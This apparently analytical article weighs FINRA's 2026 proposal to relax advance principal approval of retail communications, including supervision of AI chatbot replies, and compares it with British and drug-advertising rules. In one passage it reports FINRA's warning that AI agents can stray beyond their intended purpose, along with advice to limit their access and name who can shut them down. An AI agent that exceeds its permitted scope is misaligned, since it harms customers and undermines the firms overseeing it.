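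Under the proposal, new firms would get closer checks. For one year, they must file widely distributed material before using it. That year currently starts when they join FINRA, and many file nothing for months. The proposal would start the year at the first filing instead. Because filing requires approval, advance approval would continue for new firms, whose filings fail most often.

### Where the proposal stands

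Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA doesn't appear to have announced a next step by early December. To change the rule, FINRA would have to file a final version with the SEC and have it approved. Until then, a principal must approve retail communications in advance unless an exception applies.

FINRA filed a separate change to Rule 2210, on performance projections, in February 2026, and the SEC approved it in October. If the proposal on advance approval took as long, a filing in January 2027 would lead to a decision around September.

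The two changes are easy to confuse because both amend the same rule. The projections change will let brokers show customers targeted returns, according to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026). It deals with what a communication may contain, whereas the July proposal deals with who must check it. But the two could interact, because an AI with more freedom to discuss future returns would have more ways to mislead. A firm should probably treat those answers as high-risk.

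### Why keep advance approval?

Advance approval stops a misleading claim before anyone can act on it. It also makes a named person responsible, and marketing staff may avoid writing claims they expect that person to reject. Nobody has measured this deterrent, so a defender of the rule can fairly say that FINRA doesn't know how much harm the rule prevents.

FINRA accepts that its proposal may reduce oversight of some communications, but doesn't expect "any material loss of investor protections". It bases this on the unchanged content standards, firms' continued responsibility and the new training and surveillance duties. The change could be safe for these reasons, but FINRA has no trial or comparison to show that it would be.

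State regulators and investors' lawyers called for caution a year before the proposal. NASAA (2025), which represents state securities regulators, told FINRA that its modernisation should be "narrow and targeted" and should put investor protection first. PIABA (2025), an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, wrote that changes must strengthen investor protection. Both were responding to a broad consultation on the modern workplace, so their letters don't show what they think of this proposal.

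Keeping the current rule would do little to control live AI replies, because most of them probably fall outside it. To give retail customers the full protection of advance approval, FINRA would have to extend the requirement to individual replies. In practice, an AI could then use only stored answers. That might be right for complex products, but the FCA's savings trial suggests that a tightly limited chatbot can be a poor substitute for ordinary guidance.

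### Why let firms decide?

The current rule spreads a principal's limited time across communications with very different risks. Mannello makes this case in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, drawing on experience of reviewing advertising at Osaic, a US network of financial advisers. Mannello wants firms to concentrate on recommendations, performance figures, complex products and promotional claims. Reviewing a notice of holiday opening hours, for example, leaves a principal less time to review material about a leveraged fund.

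Brokerages had asked for something similar in 2025. ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025) reports that the Financial Services Institute, a trade association for independent brokerages and advisers, wanted a risk-based approach to reviewing and approving advertising. The institute also complained that firms registered as both brokers and advisers face extra reviews of material about their advisory services. These firms would save money if the rules changed, but they also know how much time principals spend on routine material.

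Some supporters of the proposal would go further and have firms supervise the AI system instead of its messages. They argue that approving one message out of 10,000 gives little assurance about the other 9,999, and that the main danger is that an untested system can repeat a fault in all of them. Firms would have to show that they had tested the system against FINRA's content standards and were monitoring its live replies, and that people independent of the sales team had challenged the results.

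Testing and monitoring an AI system suits the way it goes wrong better than approving single messages does. But bank regulators have left generative AI out of their guidance on model risk management, so FINRA couldn't simply adopt an agreed standard. Firms would still need people to read some conversations to find out what the tests and monitors miss.

### Can firms rate their own risks?

The argument for risk-based review assumes that firms can tell which communications are risky and will spend the time they save on reviewing those. Suppose a brokerage produces 1,000 retail communications a month and 100 of them break a rule. Its principals catch half of the violations in the communications they review if they spend half an hour on each, and 80 per cent if they spend two hours.

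| What principals read | Hours | Violations in what they read | Violations caught | Violations not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, for half an hour each | 500 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The 250 rated riskiest, for two hours each, with good ratings | 500 | 80 | 64 | 36 |
| The 250 rated riskiest, for two hours each, with poor ratings | 500 | 40 | 32 | 68 |
| The 250 rated riskiest, for half an hour each, with good ratings | 125 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

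With good ratings and the same total hours, risk-based review lets through fewer violations than reading everything. The two methods let through the same number when the quarter of communications rated riskiest contains about 63 of the 100 violations. With the poor ratings, that quarter contains fewer than 63, but more than the 25 or so expected in 250 communications picked at random.

In the last row, the firm rates its communications accurately but cuts review hours by three-quarters, and customers are less protected than before. The proposal wouldn't require firms to spend the saved hours on riskier material, and FINRA counts reduced review time as a benefit. Later surveillance might find some of the remaining violations, but only after customers had seen them.

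The evidence gives some reason to doubt firms' judgment. Principals at new brokerages approved a great deal of material that FINRA then faulted. In Britain, some approvers let ordinary investors see promotions meant for professionals, which shows that they misjudged risk as well as wording. Established firms do better, but FINRA wants to copy the model used for institutional communications, where firms already set their own procedures, and it gives no error rate for those communications. It therefore has no measured evidence that the approach works.

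Risk is especially difficult to rate for live replies. A firm can check a finished advertisement for performance data, but it has to predict what an AI will write or have software rate each reply as it appears. If 50,000 of one million conversations were high-risk and the software recognised 90 per cent of them, 5,000 high-risk conversations would still get only the lighter checks.

ICFDT (2026), which issues qualifications in derivatives and AI oversight, supports the proposal but sees a problem with the factor on the preparer's qualifications. Firms have no agreed way to prove they assessed these, so ICFDT expects them to copy the factor into their procedures and then ignore it. It wants firms to give more weight to qualifications that someone else can confirm and withdraw. ICFDT acknowledges that this would benefit organisations like itself, though its point about evidence applies to any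 qualification.

As a compromise, FINRA could list categories that always need approval and let firms decide about the rest. The proposal already does this for research reports. FINRA could add performance rankings and recommendations of complex products, for example. An AI asked about either would have to show approved text or pass the customer to a person. That would limit the damage from a bad risk rating, but FINRA would have to keep the list up to date.

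### Does a later correction protect customers?

Firms must currently file fund advertisements with FINRA before using them if the advertisements contain performance rankings or comparisons devised by the fund or a firm connected to it. The proposal would also let firms publish these advertisements immediately and file them within 10 business days. FINRA admits that investors might act on false or misleading information before anyone corrects it, but it considers the risk low.

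One of FINRA's reasons is that 13 per cent of these filings were noncompliant, compared with 24 per cent of everything filed before use. But new firms account for most of the failures in the larger group. A better comparison is with the fund communications that firms already file after use, because the rankings would join that group. About 9.6 per cent of those were noncompliant (14,479 of 150,295), so rankings failed roughly 40 per cent more often. The numbers are small, and some of the faults may have been technical.

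An error in an AI conversation is usually easier to correct than one in an advertisement, because the firm can contact the customers affected. A firm that reviews the conversations its monitor flags every day and contacts those customers promptly may protect them better than a firm whose principal approves a misleading advertisement and never looks at it again.

A correction helps much less once the customer has acted. Someone who has sold an investment during a crash, for example, can't always buy it back at the same price. For decisions like this, the firm needs to prevent the mistake or slow down the transaction.

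FINRA's 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, contains suggestions that could help, though they are meant for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Almazora reports that FINRA suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, giving them narrow access to other systems, and making clear who can shut them down. FINRA warns that agents can stray beyond their intended purpose and build on their own hallucinated errors.

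If the AI can describe a fund but can't buy it, the customer has to place the order separately. The brokerage could show the fund's main risks on the order screen, in words a principal has approved, so that the customer sees them just before committing any money, whatever the AI has said. This wouldn't correct every false impression, and it wouldn't help a customer whom the AI had persuaded not to sell.

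### What could an examiner check?

At present, an examiner can ask for an advertisement, the name of the principal who approved it and the date of approval. Under the proposal, the examiner would also have to judge whether the firm's procedures were "reasonably designed" and whether the firm had followed them. Training certificates and completed checklists would show that staff had done the work, but not whether it caught any violations.

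Several supporters of the change have asked FINRA for clearer standards. It is unclear, for example, whether a firm must look at every communication to rate its risk or may rely on a sample. Without an answer, a cautious firm may read far more than it needs to, while a careless one may treat reading 20 transcripts a month as adequate surveillance. Even if none of those 20 contained a violation, the violation rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

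FINRA could settle much of this without prescribing a sample size. It could ask each firm to state the highest violation rate consistent with its sample, separately for serious and minor violations, and to justify each rate. Firms would then have a reason to draw random samples, and examiners could compare firms.

An examiner could also test the firm's claim. Suppose a brokerage says that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation. The examiner picks 300 transcripts at random and has people read them, which takes about 50 hours. If the claim were true, the chance of finding two or more violations would be less than 4 per cent, so finding two would be good reason to investigate further. For an ordinary advertisement, the examiner can only repeat the principal's review.

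That test works only if the firm has kept all its transcripts. Some commenters would therefore make complete records the priority, because neither people nor software can review an unsaved conversation. They argue that FINRA has underestimated the cost of capturing messages from new platforms, and that firms take the blame when a vendor's software fails. They want FINRA to set minimum technical standards or protect firms that have checked their vendors carefully.

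This argument is strongest for employees who post on many outside platforms. A brokerage controls its own AI assistant, so it should find those chats easier to save. But losing even 0.5 per cent of one million conversations would leave 5,000 missing, five times the number of violations the firm says it could have. Protecting firms that check their vendors might be fair to the firms, but it would not help those 5,000 customers.

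FINRA may also change what firms have to save. It asks how difficult it is to supervise and save automatic factual messages, such as account balances and price alerts. Looser rules for these might be reasonable, but FINRA should define the category narrowly, because an AI's answer about whether a fund is safe can also be automatic, and an examiner would need to see it.

The records should also identify the people responsible for the system. ICFDT calls for firms to record who validated an AI's output or supervised that work. For live replies, the closest equivalent would be whoever approved the version in use. The firm should also record which version of the monitor checked each conversation, since a later version might have produced a different result. Without such records, an examiner could find a bad reply but not work out which check had failed. FINRA's 2027 oversight report raises the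 same concern about AI agents, warning of their "limited auditability".

FINRA is still learning about these systems. In January 2026 it was asking firms how they supervised AI agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). That is a good reason to publish worked examples and revise them as examiners see more cases, rather than leave firms to learn the standard through enforcement.

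### Britain's focus on outcomes

British rules for authorised firms are already close to what FINRA proposes. The FCA doesn't require a registered supervisor to approve each promotion that an authorised firm issues for its own products. The firm decides how to check its material, and the FCA can intervene if a promotion is misleading.

Since July 2023 the Consumer Duty has added a broader requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including communications that customers can understand and use to make decisions. Where appropriate, firms must test communications before using them. They must also monitor the outcomes customers get, and their boards must review the results at least once a year.

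A firm could check what customers believe after they talk to its AI assistant. A brokerage might ask 500 people who had discussed an income fund with the assistant whether they could lose money in it. If 100 said no, the firm would have a problem even if its reviewers had approved every reply. A survey like this can detect when true statements mislead in combination, which a reviewer may miss.

Outcomes can be hard to interpret, though. Some of those 100 customers may have believed the fund was safe before the conversation, so the firm should ask the same question of people who read only the factsheet. Customers who felt misled may also be less willing to answer.

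The FCA has kept to this approach for AI. The Mills Review, which it commissioned to consider AI's long-term effects on retail financial services, reported in July 2026. In October the FCA published examples of how firms use AI under the existing rules, and it plans no extra rules.

Britain's experience doesn't show that advance approval is unnecessary, because nobody knows what share of authorised firms' promotions is misleading. The FCA has also tightened the approval of promotions by unauthorised companies, which it doesn't supervise directly. FINRA supervises all its member firms, so by the British reasoning it could give them more freedom, provided it inspects them closely enough.

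### Drug promotion

The FDA doesn't appear to have made a comparable proposal, and it has fewer approval requirements to relax. US drug companies already mostly decide for themselves how much review each piece needs before use, as FINRA's proposal would let brokers do.

The FDA is seeking more power over consumer drug advertising. But decades of filing on first use have produced no published error rate, so FINRA can't judge from the FDA's experience how well companies' own review protects the public. If FINRA goes ahead, it could avoid the same gap by measuring noncompliance in a random sample of retail communications before the change and again a year later.
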